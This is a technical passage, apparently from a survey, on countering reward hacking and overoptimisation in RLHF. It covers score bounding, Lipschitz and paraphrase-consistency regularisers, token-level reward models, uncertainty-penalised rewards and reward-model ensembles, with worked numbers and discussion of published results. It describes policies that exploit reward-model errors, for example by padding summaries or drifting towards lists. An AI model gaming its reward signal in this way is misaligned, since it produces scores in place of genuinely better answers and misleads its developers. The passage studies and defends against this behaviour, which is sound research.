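Limiting typical scores may still leave a few enormous ones. Kwa and colleagues proved that rare, very large errors can defeat a KL penalty, and an example shows how little divergence this takes. Suppose a reference model's responses score above $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ of at least 1. The average score is 1.5, and only one response in a trillion scores above 10,000. A policy that writes one of these in every 3,000 responses raises the average score by 5, yet its KL divergence from the reference model is only about 0.006. If those scores are errors, the policy is no better than before.

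Bounding the scores prevents this. If the developer clips every score at 10, the same rise of 5 points requires a divergence of about 3, and the policy has to change a large share of its responses. More generally, if the scores for a prompt span a range of at most $R$, the best policy under a KL penalty satisfies

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \le \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{R/\lambda}.$$

With scores between 0 and 1 and $\lambda = 0.1$, a response can become at most about 22,000 times as likely as it was under the reference model. A bad response that the reference model produces once in a billion samples would remain rare, but one that it produces once in ten thousand samples could make up as much as 69% of the new policy's responses.

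The bound has to apply to each response's score. If training maximises a bounded function of the policy's average score, the policy can bring that function close to its maximum with a few enormous scores, then gain more by reducing its divergence from the reference model. Kwa and colleagues show that when errors are heavy-tailed, the resulting policy is no better than the reference model.

A bad response can still rank first after scores are bounded. Suppose a nonsensical response scores 8 and a good one scores 3. Applying $\sigma$ changes these scores to 0.9997 and 0.953, so best-of-N sampling still picks the nonsense. Policy training benefits more, because the lead shrinks from 5 points to 0.05. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the ratio of the nonsensical response's probability to the good one's is only 1.6 times what it was under the reference model. But if the response that scores 8 really is better,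 bounding removes most of the incentive to prefer it.

Kwa and colleagues also analysed selection without a KL penalty, in which a developer keeps only responses that score above a threshold. If the errors in the scores are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does, the average quality of the selected responses falls back to that of unselected ones as the threshold rises. Squashing the scores afterwards does not help, because the same responses pass an equivalent threshold.

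Light-tailed errors don't guarantee success either. In one of their examples, quality follows a standard normal distribution. Responses with a quality between −1 and 1 have normally distributed scoring errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other responses have none. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but very high scores come almost entirely from the middling responses. However strict the threshold, the average quality of the selected responses levels off at 1. (The paper gives the limit as 0, but among the middling responses the better ones are more likely to pass.)

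A developer can also choose where the scores flatten out. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) replaces each score with $\log\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, where $r_{\text{ref}}$ is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. Raising a response's original score from 3 points below the reference to equal with it adds 2.4 to the transformed score, while raising it from 3 points above to 6 points above adds only 0.05. Training therefore rewards improving poor answers more than pushing good ones into the region where high scores are least reliable. The paper reports less overfitting and better policies than with untransformed rewards.

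Bounding scores can introduce errors when extreme outcomes are real. Kwa and colleagues mention a stock-trading agent, for which clipped rewards would remove the incentive to avoid enormous losses. It is less certain that language models need a bound, since the scores of the two open reward models Kwa and colleagues examined looked mostly light-tailed. A bound also doesn't limit how quickly a score can change, so two nearly identical responses may still receive scores at opposite ends of the range.

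## Giving similar responses similar scores

A smoothness constraint prevents nearly identical responses from getting very different scores. It limits the Lipschitz constant $L$, the most a score can change per unit of distance between responses. Researchers tried this early on with simulated robots, where distance is easy to measure. Distance between texts is much harder to define, and some methods for language models use paraphrases instead.

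### What a Lipschitz constant allows

Suppose a training response scores 1 and the constant is 0.5. The score of a new response at distance 2 may differ by at most 0.5 × 2 = 1 point, so it can be anything from 0 to 2. At distance 10, the range is −4 to 6. Smoothness alone therefore permits inflated scores, since a reward model can give the response at distance 2 a score of 2 even if it deserves a 0.

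More training responses can narrow the range. If they have scores $r_i$ and lie at distances $d_i$ from the new response, its score $r$ must satisfy

$$\max_i\,(r_i - L d_i) \;\le\; r \;\le\; \min_i\,(r_i + L d_i).$$

If a second training response scores 0 and lies at distance 1, the range shrinks from 0–2 to 0–0.5. A known bad response thus limits how high similar responses can score. This is one way that adding losers found by adversarial search to the training data could protect against responses the search missed.

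A conservative reward takes the lower edge of the range. The lower edge is Lipschitz with the same constant, so a reward can be both smooth and conservative. But this reward never exceeds the best training score for the prompt, so a policy that relied on it completely would gain nothing by producing a better answer than the data contain.

The constraint limits the gap between the two scores in a comparison. With a constant of 0.5, the scores of a winner and a loser at distance 2 can differ by at most one point, so the model can't assign the winner more than a 73% chance of being preferred. The constraint therefore also stops the Bradley-Terry loss from widening gaps indefinitely.

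### Enforcing smoothness in a network

The gradient of a network's output with respect to its input measures how fast the output changes as the input moves. If the length of the gradient never exceeds $L$, the function is Lipschitz with constant $L$. A gradient penalty encourages this by adding a term to the training loss:

$$\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\zeta}\big[(\|\nabla_z r(z)\| - k)^2\big].$$

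Here $\zeta$ is the distribution of inputs at which the algorithm measures the slope, $k$ is the target slope and $\lambda$ is the weight of the penalty. This penalty discourages slopes below $k$ as well as above it. A one-sided version, with $\max(0, \|\nabla_z r(z)\| - k)^2$, discourages only slopes above $k$. Both versions act only at the sampled inputs, so the function can stay steep elsewhere.

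The effect of a gradient penalty depends on which gradient it penalises. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) penalises the gradient with respect to the policy's parameters, which favours flat optima but doesn't require similar responses to get similar scores.

Spectral normalisation constrains the network's weights. Each layer of a simple network multiplies its input by a matrix, which can stretch a vector by at most the matrix's largest singular value. If three layers can stretch their inputs by factors of 2, 3 and 1.5, and the functions between them don't stretch anything, the network's Lipschitz constant is at most 2 × 3 × 1.5 = 9. Dividing each matrix by its largest singular value lowers this limit to 1. The limit holds for every input, but it may be stricter than necessary, because a single input rarely gets the maximum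 stretch from every layer.

Weight decay, which penalizes large weights, also discourages the network from stretching small differences between inputs into large ones, but it doesn't limit how much the network can stretch them.

### Evidence from imitation learning

In imitation learning, an agent learns from recordings of an expert, without a predefined reward. The adversarial version trains a second network, the discriminator, to distinguish the expert's actions from the agent's. The agent receives more reward when the discriminator classifies its actions as more likely to be the expert's.

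Blondé, Strasser and Kalousis (2020), in *Lipschitzness Is All You Need to Tame Off-Policy Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, studied this method on simulated robots. They used at most ten demonstrations per task, each thinned to about 50 time steps. With so little data, the discriminator can memorise the expert's actions. The reward then has narrow peaks at those actions, and a slightly different action earns almost nothing.

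The agents learned off-policy, reusing experience collected by earlier versions of themselves. Without any smoothing, they earned hardly any reward. Spectral normalisation helped slightly. Adding label smoothing, which softens the discriminator's labels rather than its output function, helped much more, but the agents still performed far worse than the expert. With a gradient penalty, they came close to the expert's performance, and label smoothing then added little.

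The paper's title overstates this result. Blondé and colleagues report that a later study of more than 500,000 agents confirmed that gradient penalties and spectral normalisation work well. But the study also found that weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off parts of the network during training) often did about as well. They argue that these two methods also encourage smoothness indirectly. That is plausible, but it makes it harder to tell whether the gain came from smoothness or from a more general protection against overfitting.

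The penalty was also unnecessary when the agents learned on-policy, from fresh experience only. Two of the five robots reached their best performance sooner without it, while the other three, including the most complex, did better with it. PPO and GRPO train mainly on fresh responses, so this is the closer comparison for language models. It is still inexact, because the discriminator keeps learning as the agent changes and can correct a falsely high score, whereas a reward model in RLHF usually stays fixed.

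### Where the penalty acts

Blondé and colleagues compared three choices of $\zeta$. The first samples points on straight lines between the agent's examples and the expert's, where each example is an action together with the situation in which it was taken. The second adds random noise to the expert's examples, and the third adds it to the agent's. The first choice gave the best results on all but the easiest task.

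They explain that the lines smooth the reward along the route the agent needs to take. As the agent improves, the lines get shorter and the penalty concentrates on the remaining gap. The noisy points stay widely scattered, often in places the agent will never visit again.

They also measured how well the slope limit held at the actions the agents actually took, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score was close to 1 with the lines, between 0.1 and 0.7 with the noisy points, and near 0 without a penalty. Agents with higher scores also earned more reward. This suggests that smoothing a reward model around its training responses may not be enough if the policy later moves away from them.

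Blondé and colleagues also propose multiplying the reward by a factor below 1, which they call pessimistic. This lowers the Lipschitz constant, but using the same factor for every response only rescales the scores.

### Smooth rewards and value functions

Off-policy learning probably needs smoothness more because it trains a value function, which predicts total future reward, partly on that function's own predictions for later steps. A false peak in the reward can therefore become a false peak in the value function, which the policy then learns to pursue. Averaging the rewards of complete attempts would dilute the peak.

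Blondé and colleagues argue that a smooth reward makes the true value function smooth as well. The reasoning needs a limit on how fast small differences grow. Suppose the reward has a Lipschitz constant of $\delta$, and a small change in the situation and action grows by a factor of at most $c$ per step. The reward $k$ steps later then changes by at most $\delta c^k$ times the original change. If each further step discounts rewards by a factor $\gamma$, the value function's constant is at most

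$$\delta\,(1 + \gamma c + \gamma^2c^2 + \cdots) = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma c}, \qquad \text{provided } \gamma c < 1.$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $c = 1$, the sum is $100\delta$. With $c = 1.02$, it grows without limit, so in a long task even a very smooth reward may not give a smooth value function.

The paper's formula gives only about $7\delta$ for the case with $c = 1$. Its proof assumes that the squared length of a sum of vectors is at most the sum of their squared lengths, which is false when the vectors point the same way. The correct figure is $100\delta$ in a task where the situation and reward are the same at every step, but the paper's qualitative argument still holds.

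It matters less for language models, which usually receive one reward at the end of a response. GRPO has no learned value function.

### Losing part of the true reward

A smoothness constraint reduces real differences in reward as well as accidental ones. *Learning Causally Invariant Reward Functions from Diverse Demonstrations* (Ovinnikov, Bykovets and Buhmann, 2024) illustrates this on a small grid, where five groups of experts all move right towards a goal but take different routes. Without regularisation, the learned reward overfitted to the routes in the data. A Lipschitz penalty based on spectral normalisation gave a simpler reward, but it did not capture the gradual increase from left to right that reflected the experts' shared aim.

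Their own method, which looks for features that predict expert behaviour equally well in every group, did recover this increase. Unlike the Lipschitz penalty, it used information about which group each demonstration came from. The grid is a single visual example, but the explanation makes sense, because a limit on slope applies equally to a slope the experts share and one that belongs to a single route.

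In a second experiment, Ovinnikov and colleagues learned rewards from ten demonstrations per robot, then changed the robots' body mass and trained new policies on those rewards. This setup is closer to RLHF because the reward stays fixed while the policy learns. The table shows the true reward these policies earned when trained on rewards from AIRL, an adversarial method designed to produce reusable rewards.

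| Robot | No smoothing | Lipschitz penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ant | 581 | 1,194 |
| Walker2d | −3 | 3,388 |
| Hopper | 78 | 3,383 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,046 | 4,389 |
| Humanoid | 4,452 | 1,789 |

The Lipschitz penalty greatly improved two policies that had almost completely failed without it, but it reduced the reward on Humanoid by more than half. Results varied widely between runs, and the standard deviation on Humanoid was above 1,600 both with and without the penalty. Across all three learning methods in the paper, the penalty raised the average reward in 11 of 15 cases.

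### The problem of distance between texts

A robot's joint angle can change by a hundredth of a degree, but the smallest possible edit to text replaces, adds or removes a whole token. Changing even one token can reverse the meaning, as when "this drug is safe in pregnancy" becomes "this drug is not safe in pregnancy".

If distance is the number of changed words, these sentences are at distance 1 even though they make opposite claims. A constant of 0.5 then lets their scores differ by at most half a point, so the model can't predict more than a 62% chance that people prefer the correct one. Raising the constant to 5 fixes this, but it also lets a policy gain up to five points by adding one meaningless word. A faithful paraphrase, on the other hand, may change every word, so the constraint would barely limit how much its score could differ from the original's.

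A developer could instead measure distance between embeddings, the vectors a language model uses to represent tokens or longer passages. Gradients with respect to embeddings are easy to compute. But the embeddings of real tokens are isolated points, and a network's score can have zero slope at two of them and still change sharply in between. Penalizing the slope at real texts therefore doesn't prevent large differences between their scores.

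Measuring the slope along the line between two embedded texts, as Blondé and colleagues did with actions, would close this gap. But the points on the line don't correspond to any text, and the result depends on whether the embeddings reflect differences in quality. If the model places "safe" close to "unsafe", the constraint forces them to have similar scores. The distance measure becomes another learned model whose errors an optimiser could exploit.

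### Paraphrases in place of distance

Paraphrases make it possible to test whether similar responses get similar scores without defining a numerical distance between them. Two responses that say the same thing should score about equally, however many words differ. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into both a test and a training method.

The test applies 28 kinds of change to the pairs in RewardBench, such as paraphrases, typing errors, extra quotation marks and renamed variables in code. These changes shouldn't affect which response is better. Leading reward models often failed to pick the better response after the changes, sometimes doing worse than chance. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the correct solution always presents its final answer in one format and the wrong solution in another. Swapping the two formats cut one model's accuracy from over 95%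 to 73%.

To train a steadier reward model, Wu and colleagues had Llama-3-70B-Instruct paraphrase each response $y$ in a set of human-rated answers. With $\tilde y$ for the paraphrase and $s$ for the human rating, they minimised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - s)^2 + \alpha\,(r(x,y) - r(x,\tilde y))^2\big].$$

The first term is ordinary regression on the ratings. The second penalizes the model for scoring a response and its paraphrase differently. At $\alpha = 10$, the setting in the main experiments, a one-point difference between the two scores adds as much to the loss as an error of 3.2 points in predicting the rating.

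A simpler alternative is to add the paraphrases to the training data with the original ratings. Both losses reach zero if the model gives both versions exactly the right score. They differ when the model can't match the rating, for instance because ratings are noisy. The added data pull each version towards the rating separately, while the regulariser pulls the two versions towards each other. In the experiments the regulariser gave higher accuracy on altered pairs in all four categories, so its benefit didn't come only from extra data.

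Its results against an ordinary reward model were more mixed.

| Category | Original pairs, ordinary | Original pairs, regularised | Altered pairs, ordinary | Altered pairs, regularised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

Accuracy on altered pairs rose by three to four points in three categories, but accuracy on the original pairs fell in all four. Some of the lost accuracy may have depended on shortcuts such as the answer format. The regulariser may also have made the model less sensitive to differences in wording that people care about, and the benchmark can't separate these explanations.

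In the safety category, the regularised model was less accurate both before and after the pairs were changed. Its accuracy fell by less (5.8 points, compared with 9.2), but only because it started lower. A model that ignored its input would show no fall at all. Wu and colleagues suggest that the regularised model was less accurate because the training data lacked safety examples. They acknowledge, however, that reasoning improved even though the data also lacked coding and arithmetic examples.

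Little of the improvement came from paraphrases. Subtracting the reported drops from the original accuracies gives a rough estimate of accuracy on paraphrased pairs. This estimate rose from about 73% to 75% in safety and by half a point in chat, but fell from 64% to 60% in Chat Hard and from 82% to 79% in reasoning. Most of the improvement came from changes the model had not trained on, such as typing errors and odd formatting. This is encouraging for robustness in general, though it suggests that the regulariser did more than teach the model to recognise equivalent meanings.

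Wu and colleagues also used the reward models to choose the best of 64 responses and to select responses for fine-tuning. A judge preferred the regularised model's results to the ordinary model's in every setting, with a win rate of up to 59%. The judge, Llama-3-70B-Instruct, had also written the paraphrases, so some of its preferences may have affected both steps. The experiments didn't measure quality as optimisation became stronger, so they don't show whether the regulariser delays overoptimisation.

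The regulariser pushes the scores of equivalent responses together, but it does not separate the scores of responses whose meanings differ by one word. If the paraphraser drops a "not", the regulariser trains the reward model to give opposite claims similar scores. Wu and colleagues checked only a small number of paraphrases by hand. To make the model more sensitive to meaning, a developer could add training pairs in which a small edit makes a correct response wrong, and label the correct one as the winner.

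Consistency also doesn't limit how high a score can be. If a reward model gives both a confident, empty answer and its paraphrase an 8, the consistency penalty is zero.

### Smoothness along a single response

A language-model-based reward model can produce a score after every token, but developers normally use only the last one. Ordinary training ignores the earlier scores, so they are mostly noise. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (Nikulkov, 2026) introduces the temporally coherent reward model (TCRM), which is also trained to make the score after each token predict the score of the finished response.

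One of its two extra loss terms penalises jumps between adjacent tokens. With $y_{0..k}$ for the response up to token $k$ and $K$ for the last token, it is

$$L_{\text{smooth}} = \sum_{k=1}^{K}\big(r(x,y_{0..k-1}) - \mathrm{SG}[r(x,y_{0..k})]\big)^2.$$

SG stands for stop-gradient. It makes training treat the later score as a fixed target, so the penalty adjusts only the earlier one.

Suppose an opening leads to a final score of 4 in a quarter of the training responses and to 0 in the rest. The penalty on the opening's score is smallest when that score is the average, 1. Without the stop-gradient, training could also reduce the penalty by moving the 4 and the 0 closer together, which would make good and bad responses harder to tell apart. The earlier scores would also be wrong, because each would settle halfway between the score before it and the expected score after it.

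With the stop-gradient, training moves each score towards the average of the next one. Applied backwards from the last token, this makes the score at every token the average final score of the responses that continue from there, which is the conditional expectation of the final score given the text so far. The second loss term encourages the same result more directly by penalising the squared difference between each earlier score and the final one, again with the final score fixed.

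These terms still allow sudden changes in the score. In one example, a TCRM scored a list of Fibonacci numbers that wrongly gave 10 in place of 8, and the score fell sharply at the error. A correct conditional expectation should change when a token adds new information, but not in a direction the model could have predicted.

Nikulkov tested the models on held-out preference pairs, first with complete responses and then with only the first half of each.

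| Base model | Complete, ordinary | Complete, TCRM | First half, ordinary | First half, TCRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 86.5% | 86.5% | 52.3% | 57.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 90.3% | 90.4% | 52.0% | 74.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 93.5% | 93.6% | 60.1% | 88.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6% | 92.5% | 51.1% | 84.7% |

Accuracy on half responses rose much more in the larger models than accuracy on complete ones, which hardly changed. The abstract gives the gain as 50% to 88.9%, but the 32-billion-parameter model that reached 88.9% started from 60.1%. The scores only approximate conditional expectations, since their remaining errors can still be partly predicted from the scores themselves.

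Too much smoothing can lower accuracy. With the adjacent-token penalty alone, raising its weight from 0 to 10 lowered the Llama model's accuracy on complete responses from 92.6% to 87.3%. Nikulkov says that the stop-gradient reduces such losses, but the paper's tables, as labelled, mostly show the opposite. For example, with a weight of 1 on the second loss term, accuracy was 72.8% with the stop-gradient and 83.8% without it. Either the labels are wrong or the experiments support the stop-gradient less than the theory does.

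The main practical benefit is that training takes less memory and time. PPO needs a value function that predicts the final reward from a partial response, and a TCRM already does this. Using one frozen TCRM as both reward model and value function reduced peak memory by 27% and the time per training step by 19%, and a separate reward model gave the resulting policy similar scores to the ordinary one. Nikulkov used a language-model judge to test a different version, which trained a small set of additional weights for the value function. That version saved as much memory but no time. The judge rated the two policies about equally, preferring this version's in 33.7% of comparisons and the ordinary one in 34.3%.

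Smoothness along a response does not guarantee smoothness between responses. A TCRM could predict its own final scores perfectly and still score two paraphrases five points apart. If it overrates a certain kind of nonsense, its earlier scores will rise toward the inflated final score as the nonsense unfolds.

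## Subtracting an estimate of the reward model's uncertainty

A smooth reward model can still overrate a whole class of responses far from its training data. If the developer can estimate how uncertain each score is, a more direct protection is to deduct some of that uncertainty from the score before optimising:

$$\tilde r(x,y) = \mu(x,y) - k\,u(x,y).$$

Here $\mu$ is the best estimate of the score, $u$ is a measure of uncertainty such as the standard deviation, and $k$ sets the degree of caution.

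The calculation with 16 draws from each group shows how large the deduction has to be. The unfamiliar responses were worse, but their scoring errors had a standard deviation of 2, compared with 0.5 for the familiar responses.

| Deduction | Best familiar score | Best unfamiliar score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 | 2.53 |
| 1 standard deviation | 0.38 | 0.53 |
| 1.5 standard deviations | 0.13 | −0.47 |

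Subtracting one standard deviation isn't quite enough to reverse the order, which takes about 1.1. That threshold rises with stronger selection. It is about 2.6 with 1,000 draws from each group, so a value of $k$ that works for mild optimisation can fail under strong optimisation. The calculation also assumes that the developer knows both standard deviations exactly, but in practice they are estimates.

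### Where the formula comes from

Hahami and colleagues derive the deduction by treating the reward of a response as a random quantity with a distribution $p$. They imagine an adversary who may replace $p$ with a worse distribution $Q$, at a cost of $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the two. The pessimistic reward is the lowest total the adversary can reach:

$$\tilde r = \min_Q\,\big\{\mathbb{E}_Q[r] + \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,p)\big\}.$$

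The adversary's best choice is $Q(r) \propto p(r)\,e^{-r/\beta}$, which shifts probability towards low rewards. For this $Q$, the logarithm of $Q/p$ is $-r/\beta$ minus the logarithm of $\mathbb{E}_p[e^{-r/\beta}]$. When this goes into the KL term, the expected rewards cancel and leave

$$\tilde r = -\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p\big[e^{-r/\beta}\big].$$

If $p$ is a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this equals

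$$\tilde r = \mu - \frac{\sigma^2}{2\beta}.$$

The deduction is proportional to the variance, so doubling the standard deviation quadruples the deduction. In the 16-draw example with $\beta = 1$, the best familiar score becomes 0.76 and the best unfamiliar one becomes 0.53.

Several existing rules are special cases of the pessimistic reward. As $\beta$ grows, the adversary can make only smaller changes, and the pessimistic reward approaches the mean. As $\beta$ approaches zero, it approaches the lowest reward possible under $p$. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response a score of 3 and the other two give it −1. The mean is 2.2, the minimum is −1 and the variance is 2.56.

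| $\beta$ | Exact formula | Mean minus variance/$(2\beta)$ |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.90 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 0.54 | 0.92 |
| 0.2 | −0.68 | −4.20 |

The two versions agree closely for large $\beta$, but at $\beta = 0.2$ the normal approximation falls far below the lowest of the ten models' scores, and the ensemble doesn't justify a value that low.

Hahami and colleagues recommend the normal version anyway for small ensembles, because a handful of scores gives little information about the shape of a distribution. With five models, even the estimate of the variance has a relative error of about 71%.

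For simplicity, they also propose setting $\beta$ equal to the weight of the KL penalty in policy training, which would leave the developer nothing to tune, though they acknowledge that the two numbers have different roles. The proposal seems doubtful in practice. A KL weight of 0.01 would mean subtracting 50 times the variance, but an experiment described below used that weight and subtracted only 0.1 times the variance. Hahami and colleagues suggest that such hand-tuned values may compensate for badly calibrated variances, but their paper is theoretical and has no experiments to test this.

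A Bayesian derivation in the same paper gives $\beta\log\mathbb{E}_p[e^{r/\beta}]$, which for a normally distributed reward adds $\sigma^2/(2\beta)$ to the mean instead of subtracting it. The mathematics alone therefore does not require pessimism. The reason to subtract is the evidence that optimisers exploit errors.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

The usual way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and measure how much their scores for a response differ. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways to combine the scores $r_1,\dots,r_n$:

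- the mean;
- the minimum, which they call worst-case optimisation;
- the mean minus $c$ times the variance, which they call uncertainty-weighted optimisation.

The minimum of the models' scores has no parameters to tune, and it prevents an inflated score as long as at least one model doesn't overrate the response. The mean protects less well because one very high score can raise it.

Coste and colleagues followed the gold-reward design of Gao and colleagues, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters, a policy of 1.4 billion and proxies of 7 million to 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five proxies, which were trained on the same 46,000 prompts and differed only in the order of the data and the random starting values of the layer that outputs the score. In half of the experiments, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among human annotators.

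With best-of-N sampling and 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score by about 30% over the average single proxy when the labels were clean, and by about 75% when they were noisy. Neither conservative rule overoptimised up to N = 12,500, but the mean did when the labels were noisy.

Overoptimisation was harder to prevent with PPO. The conservative rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a KL penalty of weight 0.01. With a single reward model, the KL penalty had to be 20 times as strong to have the same effect, and final quality dropped noticeably.

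With noisy labels, the variance between the five proxies grew about 2.5-fold during PPO when the policy optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when the researchers subtracted 0.1 times the variance from that mean. Optimising the mean alone had therefore moved the policy towards responses on which the proxies disagreed, and subtracting the variance largely prevented this. Four proxies worked about as well as five, but three did noticeably worse.

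These results are now mainly of historical interest, because even the largest proxy was tiny by current standards. The gains persisted across the sizes tested, including a proxy about as large as the policy. But an ensemble multiplies the compute needed to train the reward model and score each response, as well as the storage it needs, and these requirements matter more as reward models grow.

### Estimating uncertainty with one reward model

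Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, avoid the ensemble by using the last layer of a single reward model. With $e(x,y)$ for the final hidden state, or embedding, and $\hat\phi$ for the weight vector that turns it into a score, their method adds up the embeddings of all the training responses in a matrix,

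$$M = \rho I + \sum_{\text{data}} e\,e^\top,$$

where $\rho$ is a small constant that makes $M$ invertible. The uncertainty of a new score is then

$$u(x,y) = b\,\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}.$$

Suppose 1,000 training embeddings of length 1 point in one direction, 10 point in a second and none point in a third, with all three directions at right angles to each other. With $\rho = 1$, a new response whose embedding has length 1 has an uncertainty of $0.03b$ if the embedding points in the first direction, $0.30b$ if it points in the second and $b$ if it points in the third. The developer can compute $M^{-1}$ once in advance, so each estimate takes little time.

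The theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network, and the constant $b$ isn't known in practice. Zhang and colleagues try a few values and look for one that keeps uncertainty stable late in training without lowering the reward on held-out prompts.

The way $M$ counts the data can also make the uncertainty estimate too low. If a feature has the same value in both responses of every pair, it cancels out of the Bradley-Terry loss, so the comparisons don't determine its weight. But each appearance of the feature still adds to $M$, which lowers the estimated uncertainty about that weight. A matrix built from the differences between the two embeddings in each pair would avoid this.

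Zhang and colleagues' training method, AdvPO, uses the estimate for the policy as a whole. An adversary picks the weight vector that is worst for the current policy, within the range the data leave plausible. Let $g$ be the average embedding of the policy's responses minus the average embedding of a set of reference responses, such as the preferred answers in the dataset. The adversary's choice has an exact solution, which leaves the policy to maximise

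$$\hat\phi^\top g - b\,\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g} - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The first term is the policy's average advantage over the reference responses, and the second is the uncertainty of that advantage. This penalty can be milder than one applied to each response separately. Suppose half of the policy's responses have embeddings shifted in a rare direction and the other half have embeddings shifted equally far in the opposite direction. Each response's score is uncertain, but an error in the weight for that direction would raise half of the scores and lower the other half by the same amount, leaving the average unchanged. AdvPO therefore applies no penalty for that uncertainty. If training later favours one half, $g$ grows in that direction and so does the penalty.

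The conference version of the paper, *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, tests the method on LLaMA models of 7 billion parameters with a 13-billion-parameter gold model. The researchers mislabelled 30% of the pairs and used no KL penalty to provoke severe overoptimisation. The gold score rose and then fell under ordinary PPO, but with AdvPO it stayed high and the policy remained much closer to its starting point.

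They also trained policies on human preferences, with GPT-4 and human annotators judging the results. Subtracting the last-layer uncertainty from each response's score beat ordinary PPO by 50% to 30% on Reddit summaries and by 33.5% to 27% on the dialogue dataset Anthropic HH, with the rest ties. AdvPO beat a version of PPO that had the same reference responses by 55% to 39% and 35.5% to 25%, but with only 100 and 200 test prompts, neither margin reaches two standard errors. AdvPO relied heavily on the reference responses. On the summaries, it beat a version of itself without them by 74% to 17%, almost the same as its margin over ordinary PPO.

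### Distributional reward models and weight averaging

A distributional reward model outputs a range of possible rewards instead of a single number. Hahami and colleagues describe several designs. One puts a normal distribution over the last layer's weights, so each score has its own mean and variance. Another, by Dorka (2024), learns the quantiles of the reward, and the policy then optimises the lower ones. A third extends the Bradley-Terry model to predict a distribution for each pair. Any of these can supply the $p$ in the pessimistic formula.

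Such a distribution can be wide because annotators disagree or because data is missing, and only missing data calls for caution. Suppose 10,000 annotators split evenly over whether a joke improves an answer. A model trained on their labels should predict widely varying rewards, but the average is known very precisely, so there is no reason to deduct anything. When data is missing, a network that has learned the spread of familiar labels may have to extrapolate it to unfamiliar responses, with the same risk of error as the score itself. Hahami and colleagues therefore make calibration a precondition for their formula. They recommend training on graded preferences, since the usual labels record a 51% preference and a 99% preference in the same way.

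Ramé and colleagues proposed weight averaged reward models (WARM) in 2024. As with an ensemble, the developer fine-tunes several reward models, but then averages their parameters into one network, so scoring a response takes no more compute than with a single model. If the models differed only in their last layer, the averaged network would give exactly the mean of their scores. When they differ throughout the network, it only approximates the mean, and averaging normally works only for models that started from the same pretrained network. Averaging can remove errors specific to one model. But WARM scores each response with a single network, so it can't measure how much the original models disagree about a response and lower the score accordingly.

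### Errors that every member shares

The main objection to ensembles is that their members often make the same mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five T5 reward models in two ways. The members of a "finetune" ensemble started from the same pretrained network and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. The members of a "pretrain" ensemble each came from a separate pretraining run, which takes far more compute.

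In best-of-N sampling on Reddit summaries with 3-billion-parameter reward models, the summaries chosen by a pretrain ensemble beat the supervised model's 90% of the time, compared with 87.3% for a finetune ensemble and 85.3% for the average single model. In reinforcement learning, the evaluation score fell most often with single models and least often with pretrain ensembles. But the evaluator was trained on the same preference data as the reward models. Evaluation with PaLM-2, which had not used those data, showed more reward hacking.

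Eisenstein and colleagues got most of the benefit from averaging. The plain mean was usually at or near the top, subtracting the standard deviation helped slightly only for smaller models on the summaries, and the minimum was generally worse. This seems to conflict with Coste and colleagues' finding that the conservative rules succeed where the mean fails. The results probably differ because Coste and colleagues flipped a quarter of the labels and drew up to 12,500 responses, while Eisenstein and colleagues used human labels and drew at most 64. Deductions matter more when errors are larger and selection is stronger, as the 16-draw calculation suggests.

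Eisenstein and colleagues then looked for habits that the trained policies had acquired and found five that even pretrain ensembles failed to prevent:

- Answers to requests for help took the form of a list about half the time.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length.
- A measure of how much those summaries copied from the post also doubled.
- Summaries trained for factual accuracy became much shorter.
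- The same summaries left out numbers.

The lists are the most telling case. Only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the data were lists, so the comparisons provided little evidence that lists were better. Yet three of the five single-model policies and the ensemble's policy moved strongly towards them. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well for cases close to the boundary between good and bad, but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same way.

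In the 16-draw example, suppose all five members of an ensemble share three-quarters of the error variance in each group. The total error for unfamiliar responses still has a standard deviation of 2, but the members' scores now differ by a standard deviation of only 1. For familiar responses, that standard deviation is 0.25. Averaging the five scores only reduces the standard deviation of the error for unfamiliar responses to about 1.79. After a deduction of 1.5 times the disagreement, the highest unfamiliar score is 0.66 and the highest familiar score is 0.42, so the worse response now wins despite a deduction that was large enough before.

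In *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026) consider $n$ reward models drawn independently from the same training process. They prove that, as $n$ grows, a policy optimised for the models' mean score under a KL penalty approaches the policy optimised for the expected score of that process. The gap in true reward between the two policies shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$. If the expected score equals the true reward, a large enough ensemble eliminates reward hacking. Otherwise, the policy converges to one that exploits the remaining bias. Models that differ only in their random seed share any bias in the preference data, so adding more of them would not remove it.

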